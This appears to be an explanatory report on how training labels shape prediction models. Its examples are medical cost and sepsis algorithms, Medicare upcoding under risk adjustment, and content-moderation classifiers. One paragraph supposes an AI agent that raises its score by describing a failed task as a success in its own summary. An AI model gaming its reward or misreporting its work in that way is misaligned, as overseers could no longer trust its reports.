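| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
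| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each algorithm was best at finding the outcome it had learned to predict, but the differences in accuracy were modest. The Black share, however, nearly doubled from one label to another. Even with the best label, it was well below the simulation's 46.5%. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, whereas a real algorithm has to predict them from the previous year's claims.

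The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to replace the cost label with an index of predicted health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

This failure came from the developers' choice of objective, not from the ICD. They chose another column of the same record as the objective, even though diagnosis codes were already among the algorithm's inputs. The repair used labels built from those codes.

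Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem, because developers usually test a model against the label they trained it on. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) formalizes the problem. If illness causes spending, then spending is an unbiased proxy for illness when it does not depend on group among equally ill people. Otherwise, fitting the proxy more closely can worsen the bias. For example, a developer might fit separate cost models for Black and white patients to improve accuracy. Because Black patients cost less at the same level of illness, the separate models would lower their scores. A second proxy without this bias can reveal the problem, as the blood tests did here.

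### Counting sepsis

Coding habits also change over time, which can look like a change in disease. *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals* (Rhee, Dantes and colleagues, 2017) counted sepsis in the same hospitals in two ways. One count used the explicit codes for severe sepsis and septic shock. The other used clinical criteria: a blood culture, at least four days of new antibiotics (fewer if the patient died or left for a hospice or another hospital), and evidence of a failing organ, such as a doubling of creatinine.

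The coded rate rose by 10.3% a year between 2009 and 2014, or about 63% over the five years. The rate based on the clinical criteria rose by 0.6% a year, which was not statistically significant.

Part of the explanation is that hospitals became more likely to code sepsis when patients had it. The share of patients meeting the clinical criteria who also received an explicit code rose from 24.9% to 30.5%, or by about 22%. That is far less than 63%, so hospitals were probably also giving the codes to more patients who did not meet the criteria. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* (2015) cites evidence that greater awareness of sepsis and financial incentives both encouraged coding.

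More coding can also make treatment look more successful. Suppose 30 of 100 coded patients die. If coders start including 50 patients with milder illness, 5 of whom die, the death rate falls from 30% to 23% even though no patient has fared better. In the coded data, the hospital death rate among sepsis patients fell by 7.0% a year. By the clinical criteria, it fell by 3.3% a year, and the combined rate of death or discharge to a hospice did not change significantly.

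Doctors on the research team then read the full records of 510 hospital stays. The clinical criteria had caught 70% of the sepsis cases, compared with 32% for the explicit codes. But on review, 30% of the patients who met the criteria did not have sepsis, and neither did about a quarter of those with the codes.

Sepsis labels also depend on what clinicians choose to measure. Rhee and colleagues left lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, out of their main trend because hospitals were testing for it more and more often. When they included it and counted untested patients as normal, sepsis appeared to rise by 3.5% a year.

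Two definitions can produce similar totals but identify different patients. *Varying Estimates of Sepsis among Adults Presenting to US Emergency Departments* compared three sets of sepsis criteria on national data from 2002 to 2018. The yearly estimates were fairly similar, from 220,000 to 450,000, but few patients met more than one set.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals want to recognise sepsis early because prompt treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds the records of much of the American hospital system, released a model for this purpose, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates the score several times an hour.

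According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), Epic trained the first version of its sepsis prediction tool on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and defined onset as the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The label therefore recorded when clinicians recognised sepsis, and patients whose sepsis they missed were labelled as not having it.

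Evaluators usually measure such models by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, using a definition of sepsis based largely on clinical signs, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

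In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) then varied which predictions they counted, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUROC was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they included only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria. When they also excluded scores from after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis.

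*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports results from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of the first version. The study that found 0.83 identified sepsis by ICD codes, which are close to the label Epic used in training. It also took place at a different hospital, so the choice of label may not explain the whole difference. Epic (2021) defended the model by citing an independent study in which its warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. The warnings may help busy staff as reminders even if the model ranks patients poorly.

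Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus. That consensus, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection and a measured decline in organ function. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the first.

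The improvement cannot all be attributed to the new label, because Epic also changed the type of model and let each health system tune it on local data. The comparison used Sepsis-3 as the standard, which favours a model trained on it. The comparison also left out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because those patients became septic in their first hour, before the model had a blood count. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of the remaining cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

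In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the second version of the sepsis model on Sepsis-3. They scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis for 198,494 encounters at one Massachusetts health system, which separates the effect of the definition from the effect of the model.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
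|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The model ranked patients most accurately when tested against SEP-1, a definition it had not trained on. SEP-1 identifies fewer and sicker patients, of whom 22% died in hospital, compared with 14% under Sepsis-3. Severe cases may be easier to pick out. A mismatch between the training label and the test label therefore does not always lower a model's measured accuracy.

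The second version also depends less on clinicians' suspicions. Its AUROC under Sepsis-3 did not fall when Dutta and colleagues kept only scores from before the order for antibiotics or blood cultures, though it dropped to 0.75 when they kept only those from before the first lactate order. But the new label, like the old one, misses some cases of sepsis. To count as suspected, an infection requires both a culture and antibiotics, so, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge, a patient whose sepsis nobody treated is recorded as not having it.

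### An illness before it had a code

A new disease may not have a label yet. Patients began to describe lasting symptoms after COVID-19 in the spring of 2020 and named the condition long COVID, but American clinicians had no specific code for it until October 2021. Before then, official advice was to use B94.8, a residual code for the after-effects of "other specified" infectious diseases, which also covered the after-effects of unrelated infections.

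Researchers who wanted to find these patients needed another label. *Identifying who has long COVID in the USA* (Pfaff, Girvin et al., 2022) used attendance at a specialist long COVID clinic. Its model, trained on the records of 597 clinic patients and a much larger group of other people who had had COVID-19, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.92. But patients need a referral, time off and a clinic within travelling distance to attend, so the model could learn signs of access to care along with signs of illness.

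The new code, U09.9, did not remove this problem. In *Coding long COVID*, Pfaff, Madlock-Brown and colleagues (2023) examined 33,782 patients given the code and found that the group skewed towards women, white people and residents of areas with little poverty.

England introduced its own long COVID codes for family doctors in late 2020. *Clinical coding of long COVID in English primary care* (Walker, MacKenna and colleagues, 2021) reports that doctors had entered them for 23,273 of 58 million patients by April 2021. A national survey that March had estimated that 1.1 million people in the United Kingdom had long COVID symptoms. About a quarter of practices had never used the codes, and the recorded rate was more than twice as high in practices with one brand of software as in those with another. An algorithm trained on these codes would therefore have learned a good deal about how practices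 differed in recording the condition.

### Predicting the next code

Some recent models learn from entire coded histories the way language models learn from text, with medical events in place of words. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes one, Delphi-2M, which was trained on data from about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British research study. Its vocabulary consists mainly of three-character ICD codes, plus entries for sex, body mass, smoking, alcohol and death. The 68-year-old's A41.9 becomes A41, and her M17.11 becomes M17, so the model's input does not show which knee hurts or how much.

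At each point in a person's medical history, Delphi-2M estimates a rate for every possible next event. If the rate is 0.3 a year for high blood pressure and 0.2 for everything else combined, the expected wait for the next event is 1/(0.3 + 0.2), or two years, and there is a 60% chance that it will be high blood pressure. Training raises the probability of the recorded events that came next, at the times when they came, so an illness affects this objective only when someone records it.

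The model covers more than 1,000 diseases, and for many of them it is about as accurate as models built for a single disease. Its average AUROC was about 0.76 on British participants held out of training and about 0.67 on 1.9 million people in Denmark, whose records were not used in training. A single blood test predicted diabetes better than the whole coded history did.

Shmatko and colleagues also found that the model had learned patterns that came from how the records were collected. UK Biobank combines hospital records, family doctors' records and participants' own reports, and not every source is available for everyone. Sepsis appears mostly in hospital records, so the model predicted higher rates of it for people whose other diagnoses had also come from a hospital. Participants had to be alive to join, usually between the ages of 40 and 70, so the data contain no deaths before enrolment.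 Participants were also healthier and better off than the general population.

Epic has trained larger models of this kind on 115 billion events from 118 million patients (*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025). Their vocabulary is richer than Delphi-2M's and includes diagnoses, medications, procedures, types of visit, and laboratory results sorted into ranges. To make a prediction, a model generates many possible futures for a patient. If 30 of 100 include a stroke code, the estimated risk is 30%. On 78 tasks, such as predicting diagnoses and the length of hospital stays, the models generally matched or beat models trained for each task separately.

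These results show that coded histories contain a lot of information about future coded histories. That may be what a manager needs to plan hospital beds, but it is less useful for finding untreated illness. If doctors are going to overlook a patient's illness, the correct prediction is that no code for it will appear. A model also cannot predict a code that came into use after its training records end.

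### What notes, tests and images can add

Developers can use sources other than codes. The notes on the 68-year-old include the doctor's doubt and the patient's trouble with stairs, and a language model can now read them. Dutta and colleagues suggest that future sepsis models could take signs such as confusion or a suspected infection from clinicians' notes. Laboratory values gave a steadier count of sepsis than codes did, and in the knee-pain study, X-rays contained information about pain that the radiologists' grade left out.

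Doctors' notes and test results change what an algorithm is trained to predict only if developers use them to build a new label, as Epic did when it replaced billed sepsis with measured organ function. If the manufacturer of the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had added every doctor's note to the input but kept cost as the label, the algorithm would have predicted cost more accurately. Notes that mention missed appointments might even have helped it identify patients on whom the health system would spend little.

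These sources also share some of the codes' gaps. A laboratory value exists only if a clinician ordered the test, and a note exists only if the patient came in.

The care-management programme offers some evidence on how much a fuller record helps by itself. Doctors saw information from patients' health records alongside the score and made the final enrolment decisions. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of the score would have given 26.9%.

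## What happened when payment followed medical codes

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, uses diagnosis codes to set many of its payments. When Medicare changes the payment attached to a code, patients' health does not change overnight, so a sudden shift in the codes mostly reflects a response to the money. The effort model predicts that people direct their effort to whatever raises the recorded features most easily, and these payment changes can test that prediction on people who know the rules.

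### Hospitals and the price of a complication

Medicare pays hospitals a fixed price for most stays, regardless of what the patient's care costs. The codes on the bill place the stay in a diagnosis-related group (DRG). Each group has a weight that reflects the average care its patients need, and a higher weight means a higher price.

In the 1980s many groups came in pairs, with a higher price for patients who had complications. Older patients went into the higher-priced group even without complications. Because patients without complications cost about the same at any age, Medicare dropped the age rule in 1988 and recalculated the prices. According to NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements*, the higher price in each pair rose by 11% on average and the lower one fell by 6%. If the prices in a pair had been $5,000 and $4,000, they would have become $5,550 and $3,760,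 and coding a complication would have added $1,790 to the payment instead of $1,000.

Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, used a 20% sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991 to study a reform that caused large price changes for 43% of admissions. Hospitals responded mainly by upcoding, or moving patients into better-paid codes, which earned them an estimated $330 million to $425 million more a year. They upcoded most where prices rose most, and for-profit hospitals responded especially strongly.

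Hospitals could also have admitted more patients with the better-paid diagnoses or treated them more intensively. Dafny found little evidence of either, so the new prices changed the records much more than the care. However, billing data cannot show whether the additional patients coded with complications really had them. Some hospitals may have started recording real complications they had previously left out.

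Providers can change what they record before payments change. In 2018 Medicare announced that, from October 2019, payments to skilled nursing facilities would depend more on diagnoses. *Too Sick to be True?* used hospital claims to estimate what would have happened without the new rule. After the announcement, nursing facilities recorded 0.83 more diagnoses per claim than hospital trends predicted, an increase of 7.1%. Excluding the year between the announcement and the new payments, the increase was 10.6%. The later data cover the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have changed who went to nursing facilities.

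### One extra code in Medicare Advantage

More than half of the people eligible for Medicare Advantage now choose it over traditional Medicare. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each member, and the insurer covers the member's care. The government adjusts the amount by a risk score, a prediction of how much the member's care will cost. Without this adjustment, insurers would profit from attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones.

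The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, fits the scoring formula to claims from traditional Medicare. The formula sorts diagnosis codes into condition categories and adds a fixed amount to the score for each category. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) gives the example of Mr. Smith, a 73-year-old with diabetes and heart failure. His insurer reviews his medical records and finds he also meets the definition of morbid obesity.

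| Part of the score | Without the extra code | With the extra code |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 70 to 74 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Heart failure | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Diabetes and heart failure together | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Morbid obesity | 0 | 0.186 |
| Total | 1.034 | 1.220 |
| Payment for the year | $10,943 | $12,911 |

To calculate the payment, CMS divides the total by 1.067, which keeps the average score in traditional Medicare at 1, and then reduces it by 5.9%. The law requires at least this reduction because private plans record more diagnoses. CMS then multiplies the result by $12,000, the amount this plan receives for an average member. The extra code raises the payment by $1,968, or 18%, although Smith's health is the same in both cases and the care may be too. A doctor in traditional Medicare would gain little from adding the code, because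 Medicare pays that doctor mainly for procedures.

### How much higher the scores run

People who choose private plans may differ in health from those who don't, so comparing the two groups' risk scores directly cannot isolate the effect of coding. In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) therefore looked at whole counties. Switching from traditional Medicare to private plans does not itself change a county's average health, so if the county's average risk score rises as people switch, the likely cause is a change in recording. For example, if 10% of a county's beneficiaries switch and their scores rise by 6% as a result, the county's average rises by about 0.6%.

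Geruso and Layton estimated that members' scores were 6% to 16% higher than they would have been in traditional Medicare. The method assumes that people's health did not happen to worsen in the counties where private plans were growing. It also measures only the size of the difference, so it cannot distinguish correct extra codes from false ones.

The latest official estimates come from *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. MedPAC compares groups with the same age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and institutional status, such as living in a nursing home, and attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. By this measure, private plans' scores were 17% higher than traditional Medicare's in 2023 and 14% higher in 2024, and MedPAC projects that they will be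 10% higher in 2026. After the 5.9% reduction, about 4% remains (1.10 × 0.941 = 1.035), at a cost of $22 billion that year.

If members of private plans were sicker than other people with the same characteristics, this method would overstate the effect of coding. When MedPAC added more characteristics, the result changed little, and several recent studies using other methods produced slightly higher estimates. MedPAC's figure is an average, and insurers vary widely around it. In 2024 the ten largest ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare to about 20% above it.

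### Taking codes out of the formula

In 2015 Geruso advised regulators to give less weight to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate (UT Austin, 2015). CMS later did something similar with V28, a new version of the formula that removed about 2,000 diagnosis codes from payment. V28 determined a third of the adjustment in 2024, two thirds in 2025 and all of it in 2026. Angina and protein-calorie malnutrition are among the conditions that no longer count toward payment (Marr, Ryan and Meyers, 2026, *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers*).

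V28 also gives the same value to diabetes with and without complications, because private plans recorded the complications far more often than traditional Medicare did. The codes still distinguish the two, so the change makes the payment objective coarser without removing detail from the record.

*Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year* (Johnson, 2026) calculated the 2024 scores under both formulas. Private plans' scores were 18% higher than traditional Medicare's under the old formula and 9% higher under V28. Both calculations used the same diagnoses, so the drop comes entirely from the formula. Marr and colleagues made a similar comparison using 2021 diagnoses and found that V28 lowered the average score by 5.8%. It lowered SCAN's score by 17.9% and left Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan's almost unchanged. In general, scores fell most for the insurers that coded most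 intensively.

There is still plenty to gain from recording the codes that count toward payment. Among the ten conditions that had contributed most to the gap, Johnson found that codes V28 kept accounted for 70% of the difference in recording, and codes it removed accounted for the other 30%. Most of that 70% involved diabetes, heart failure, chronic lung disease and morbid obesity, which was the condition added to Smith's record.

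Less is known about how insurers changed their coding in response. The 2024 scores depend on diagnoses from 2023, before V28 affected any payments. Marr and colleagues found that scores fell in 2024 at some of the most exposed insurers, including SCAN, Kaiser and Cigna, and suggest that these insurers could not adapt immediately. But the new formula would have lowered their scores even if they had kept coding as before, so the decline shows only that any extra coding did not make up for the loss.

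MedPAC's 10% for 2026 is also a projection. It assumes that coding intensity keeps growing by 0.7 percentage points a year, the rate under the old formula between 2023 and 2024, and does not explicitly allow for insurers adapting to V28. MedPAC had seen coding intensity grow faster after an earlier revision that removed codes. Correa and Patil's *The Game(ing) isn’t Over* points to another precedent. In 2018, when the 5.9% reduction took full effect, coding was still adding about 4% to payments, net of that cut. By 2022 it was adding about 10%.

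### Chart reviews and AI tools

Much of the additional coding comes from two practices. In a chart review, the insurer searches medical records for diagnoses missing from the doctor's bill. In a health risk assessment, a member answers questions about their health, often at an annual check-up or home visit. MedPAC estimates that together these practices brought insurers $34 billion in 2023 and accounted for about half of the coding gap. In 2022, assessments were the only source for 5.7 million recorded conditions, meaning that no doctor or hospital provided a service for them that year.

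Several lawsuits allege that insurers use chart reviews to add missing codes but not to check the codes they have already submitted. Adding missing codes without removing false ones inflates the total, even if every addition is correct. If a set of records has ten missing codes and ten false ones, adding the missing ten leaves the total ten too high.

Insurers can use AI to do this faster. MedPAC cites material from 2020 on using AI to pick out the charts most likely to bring in revenue, and KFF reports that AI tools now assist in some chart reviews. Correa and Patil describe companies selling AI coding tools and training programmes for the switch to V28. None of these sources estimates how much AI has added to risk scores. In 2025, CMS announced that it would use "enhanced technology" to help audit insurers' codes.

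An AI tool's effect will depend partly on the labels used to train it. A tool trained to predict which charts will yield additional payment would not be rewarded for finding a false code. It would behave differently if it were trained on auditors' corrections that both add missing codes and remove false ones. Software that drafts a doctor's notes could raise scores without suggesting any codes, because a diagnosis counts only if the medical record supports it. A draft that lists every condition mentioned during a visit may support more diagnoses than a note the doctor wrote in a hurry.

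From 2027, CMS will ignore chart-review diagnoses that an insurer has not linked to a particular medical visit, and it expects this to reduce payments by about 1.5%. Only a third of the diagnoses that chart reviews added in 2022 were unlinked, according to KFF. Brookings (2026) notes that insurers might recapture most of the excluded diagnoses by other means, in which case CMS would need a larger general reduction.

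### Fuller records, inflated records and changes in care

A higher risk score can mean that a plan records real illness more completely, that it records illness its members do not have, or that its members' care has changed. Insurers have a reasonable case for the first explanation. Doctors in traditional Medicare need only enough codes to justify the service, and MedPAC agrees that they leave diagnoses out. If Smith is morbidly obese, the longer record is the accurate one.

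MedPAC cites a study by Oseran and colleagues that used laboratory data and medical records to compare actual illness in private plans and traditional Medicare. Obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in the private plans, but in the payment data those plans reported obesity 96% more often and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. Sicker members therefore do not explain the extra codes, but the codes could still be correct. For example, if 30% of people in both groups are obese, and traditional Medicare records 12% while private plans record 24%, the private plans' records are more accurate.

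Audits show that some codes are false. Preliminary results show net overpayments in 71 of 90 audits covering 2011 to 2013. The audits cannot show how much of the gap comes from inflated coding, because traditional Medicare's records contain errors too.

Payments can be too high even when every code is correct. Suppose 20 of 100 people have a disease that adds $5,000 a year to the cost of care for each of ten severe cases and $1,000 for each of ten mild ones. If doctors in traditional Medicare record only the severe cases, the formula will attach almost $5,000 to the code. A private plan that correctly records all 20 cases will then receive almost $100,000 for care that costs $60,000. More accurate coding does not by itself justify higher payments, because CMS set the prices using less complete records.

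Insurers also dispute the size of the gap. AHIP (2025), an insurers' trade group, argued that CMS had effectively rebutted MedPAC by keeping the reduction at 5.9%. But 5.9% is the legal minimum, and CMS has never gone above it, so keeping it there is weak evidence about the size of the gap. Buck's *MedPAC* (2026), a memo for the insurer-backed Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS officials that put the gap at 1.5% to 2%. That estimate is for the gap that would have remained in 2022 after the 5.9% reduction if V28 had already been in force, so the comparable MedPAC figure is 4% for 2026, not 10%. *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026) adds that the officials' estimate assumes insurers would not have changed their coding, so it probably overstates how much V28 achieves.

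The evidence that payment by code changes care is weaker. MedPAC describes a working paper on patients whose doctors joined corporate primary care practices. The patients' risk scores rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five, but their use of care and their prescription-based risk scores didn't rise to match. If the practices had been finding and treating a lot of neglected illness, prescriptions would probably have risen too. AAFP, an association of family doctors, reported that when CMS removed codes from the formula, some commenters feared doctors would neglect conditions that no longer raised payments. The hospitals in Dafny's study barely changed their care when prices changed, which makes a large effect less likely, but the study didn't test the management of long-term illness.

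### From insurers to trained models

The risk formula is a model trained on labels. CMS fits it to records from doctors who gain little by listing diagnoses, then applies it to insurers who gain a lot by doing so. Any model trained on insurers' codes has a related problem. For example, a system that predicts a patient's next code will partly learn which patients are likely to have a chart review.

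The comparison with training a model's behaviour is looser, because insurers help write their own labels. The program that checks Mei Davis's return reads the database directly, so the agent cannot raise its score by describing a failed return as a success. If the developers scored the agent on its own summary of the conversation, it could improve the record without improving the service, as the hospitals did.

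Insurers and nursing facilities also read new rules and prepare for them, while a language model in training first has to find a shortcut by chance. But an insurer that submits false codes risks an audit or a fraud case, whereas a model is penalized for a false record only if its developers included a penalty.

*Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* uses a technique for detecting such gaming to rank Medicare Advantage contracts by how intensively insurers code people who have just left traditional Medicare. It compares people in the same local market who had similar risk scores the year before, when their new insurer had no influence over their records.

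## Content moderation categories in use

Online platforms moderate content by removing, hiding or labelling posts that break their rules. Most lack the staff to read every post, so they train classifiers on a fixed list of categories. Each platform writes its own list, so the same post can break a rule on one site and match no category on another.

### From a written policy to an action

A platform starts with a moderation policy written in ordinary prose. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. Only 242 of Bluesky's words and 1,854 of Meta's describe the categories. The rest give the reasons for the rules and explain how to apply them, including the exceptions.

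The platform's staff turn this policy into a list of categories and a guide for annotators, who label thousands of example posts. In the guide, staff must specify whether annotators should report a post's features or judge whether it breaks the rule, a choice that changed the labels in the dress-code experiment. A classifier trained on the labels gives each new post a score between 0 and 1 for every category. Developers choose thresholds, and a score above a threshold triggers an action. For example, if a platform hides posts that score above 0.9 for harassment and sends those between 0.5 and 0.9 to a moderator, a person would read a post that scores 0.7.

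OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a classifier trained on labelled examples is not given the policy. It has to infer the rules from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. An exception in the policy affects the classifier only if annotators applied it to enough examples.

OpenAI runs a free moderation service with 13 categories, seven of which work only on text. If a developer submits only an image, the service returns a score of 0 for all seven, so a hateful cartoon gets the same hate score as a harmless photograph. In OpenAI's tests on text, the service's average precision, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.95 for sexual content and 0.64 for threatening harassment. Rare categories tend to score lower on this measure, so the gap may not be entirely due to the classifier.

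### One post under several lists

Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments by their likely effect on a conversation. A trade directory's entry, *Google (Jigsaw - Perspective API)*, lists six attributes. *AILuminate*, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how AI systems respond to dangerous requests in 12 hazard categories. The table shows both lists alongside OpenAI's.

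| Subject | Perspective | OpenAI's moderation service | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudeness and insults | Toxicity, severe toxicity, insult | Harassment | None |
| Attacks on a group | Identity attack | Hate, threatening hate | Hate |
| Threats and violence | Threat | Threatening harassment, violence, graphic violence | Violent crimes |
| Swearing | Profanity | None | None |
| Sexual content | None | Sexual, sexual content involving minors | Sexual content, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation |
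| Self-harm | None | Self-harm, intent, instructions | Suicide and self-harm |
| Help with other crimes | None | Illicit, violent illicit | Nonviolent crimes, indiscriminate weapons |
| Privacy, defamation, intellectual property | None | None | One category for each |
| Advice on elections, money, health or law | None | None | Specialized advice |

Someone might post a photograph of a nurse with the words "She was rude to my mother. She finishes at nine and walks home along Mill Lane. Go and tell her what you think." Such a post reveals where a private person will be and encourages strangers to confront her.

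Perspective has no privacy attribute. The post contains no swearing or explicit threat, and "rude" is at most a mild insult. OpenAI's list has no privacy category either. Its nearest match is harassment, which covers inciting harassing language towards any target, but a high harassment score would not distinguish the post from ordinary name-calling. AILuminate does have a privacy category, but it is a benchmark for testing chatbots, not moderating posts.

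Bluesky's moderation service mainly uses nine labels, including "rude", "intolerance" and "threat", and none clearly fits the nurse's post. Majumdar and colleagues added a residual label, "other-unsafe", when they gave Bluesky's labels to language models. The nurse's post would probably get that label, but a count of "other-unsafe" posts would not show how often people publish someone's movements.

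All this follows from the definitions alone. A classifier might still give the post a high threat score if its training examples included similar posts that annotators had labelled as threats.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no help with moving to another service. Many researchers used Perspective's scores for measurement, and after it closes they will not be able to score new posts on the same scale as old ones. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from the closure for their fields. OpenAI's service is still running, and MLCommons now offers AILuminate's safety tests in English, French and Chinese.

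### Testing a classifier under different rules

Two lists can also divide the same subject differently. For *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) built one taxonomy to train a classifier and another to test it. The training taxonomy has 15 hate-related categories, and the test taxonomy has four. The test taxonomy separates pornography from erotic content and sexual assault from sexual harassment, while the training taxonomy groups sexual material mainly by how explicit it is. None of the most detailed categories in one taxonomy matches a single category in the other.

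A small language model was first trained on public safety datasets, without any labels from the taxonomy used to test it. Of the violations it flagged in the test, 91% were correct, but it found only 46% of all violations. Adding 4.4 million generated examples that contrasted neighbouring categories, such as physical violence and kidnapping, raised the share of violations found to 95% but lowered the share of correct flags to 76%. The poor transfer therefore came partly from the public labels, which seldom make such fine distinctions.

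Majumdar and colleagues tested transfer on 1,000 random Bluesky posts. Two researchers labeled each post, and a third resolved disagreements. The annotators judged 2.7% of the posts unsafe. The team then tested Llama Guard 4, which Meta had trained on its own safety taxonomy, and Llama 4, the general-purpose model Meta had built Llama Guard 4 from.

| Model | Rules in the prompt | Posts flagged | Flagged posts that were unsafe | Unsafe posts found |
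|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own taxonomy | 11.5% | 9% | 42% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's policy | 7.5% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 4 | Bluesky's policy | 6.7% | 30% | 83% |

Llama Guard did better when given the new policy, but still worse than the model without the specialised training. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed taxonomy makes a model harder to steer. The different material may also have contributed, because Meta trained Llama Guard to check conversations with chatbots, not social media posts. The random sample contained fewer than 30 unsafe posts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the ranking was the same in two other samples with many more unsafe posts.

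With its own taxonomy, Llama Guard also flagged 15% of posts from verified news organisations, charities, universities and similar bodies. The annotators found none of these posts unsafe. Such organisations often have to mention violence or abuse to report on it.

Counter-speech, in which someone quotes abuse to condemn it, creates a similar difficulty. OpenAI warns developers that even a chatbot's refusal can trigger its moderation service if the refusal discusses harmful content. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, are even harder to classify because the same sentence can be friendly from one speaker and abusive from another. A classifier that receives only the text must give both the same score, however carefully annotators labelled its examples. Adding a "reclaimed" category would not help unless the classifier also received information about the speaker or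 the conversation.

### Classifiers that read the policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of language models that take a policy and a piece of content and decide whether the content breaks the policy. A gaming forum could, for example, supply a rule against posts about cheating. The models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. OpenAI had developed the method for internal use by rewarding a model when its verdicts matched those of human experts, so that it learned to apply policies in general. The models remain available for download on OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page. In March 2026 the company added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

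OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the experts' labels for all of them. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b succeeded on 46.3% of items, compared with 32.5% for the model it was based on. This measure is demanding, since with five policies and independent errors, a model would need to be right about 86% of the time on each policy to reach 46.3%.

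Newer models also accept written rules. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes one that handles text and images in several languages and can list the categories a post violates. Shieldstral, the finished version of Calvi and colleagues' model, answers one yes/no question at a time, such as "Does this content promote violence?" On their unfamiliar taxonomy, it scored 0.91 on F1, a measure that combines the share of flagged items that are violations with the share of violations found. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 0.94.

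Results on ordinary posts can be very different. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Shieldstral Bluesky's policy and the 1,000 random posts, its F1 was 0.13. It found nearly all the unsafe posts but also flagged about a third of the safe ones. The score was low partly because unsafe posts are rare. If half the posts were unsafe, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give an F1 of about 0.84. But platforms have to work with the real proportions, and hiding a third of harmless posts would be unacceptable.

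General-purpose models did better. Given Bluesky's full policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 on the random posts. Bluesky's own system flagged no safe posts but found only 12% of the unsafe ones, for an F1 of 0.22. The annotators used Bluesky's own labels, so missing categories probably do not explain most of the unsafe posts the system missed.

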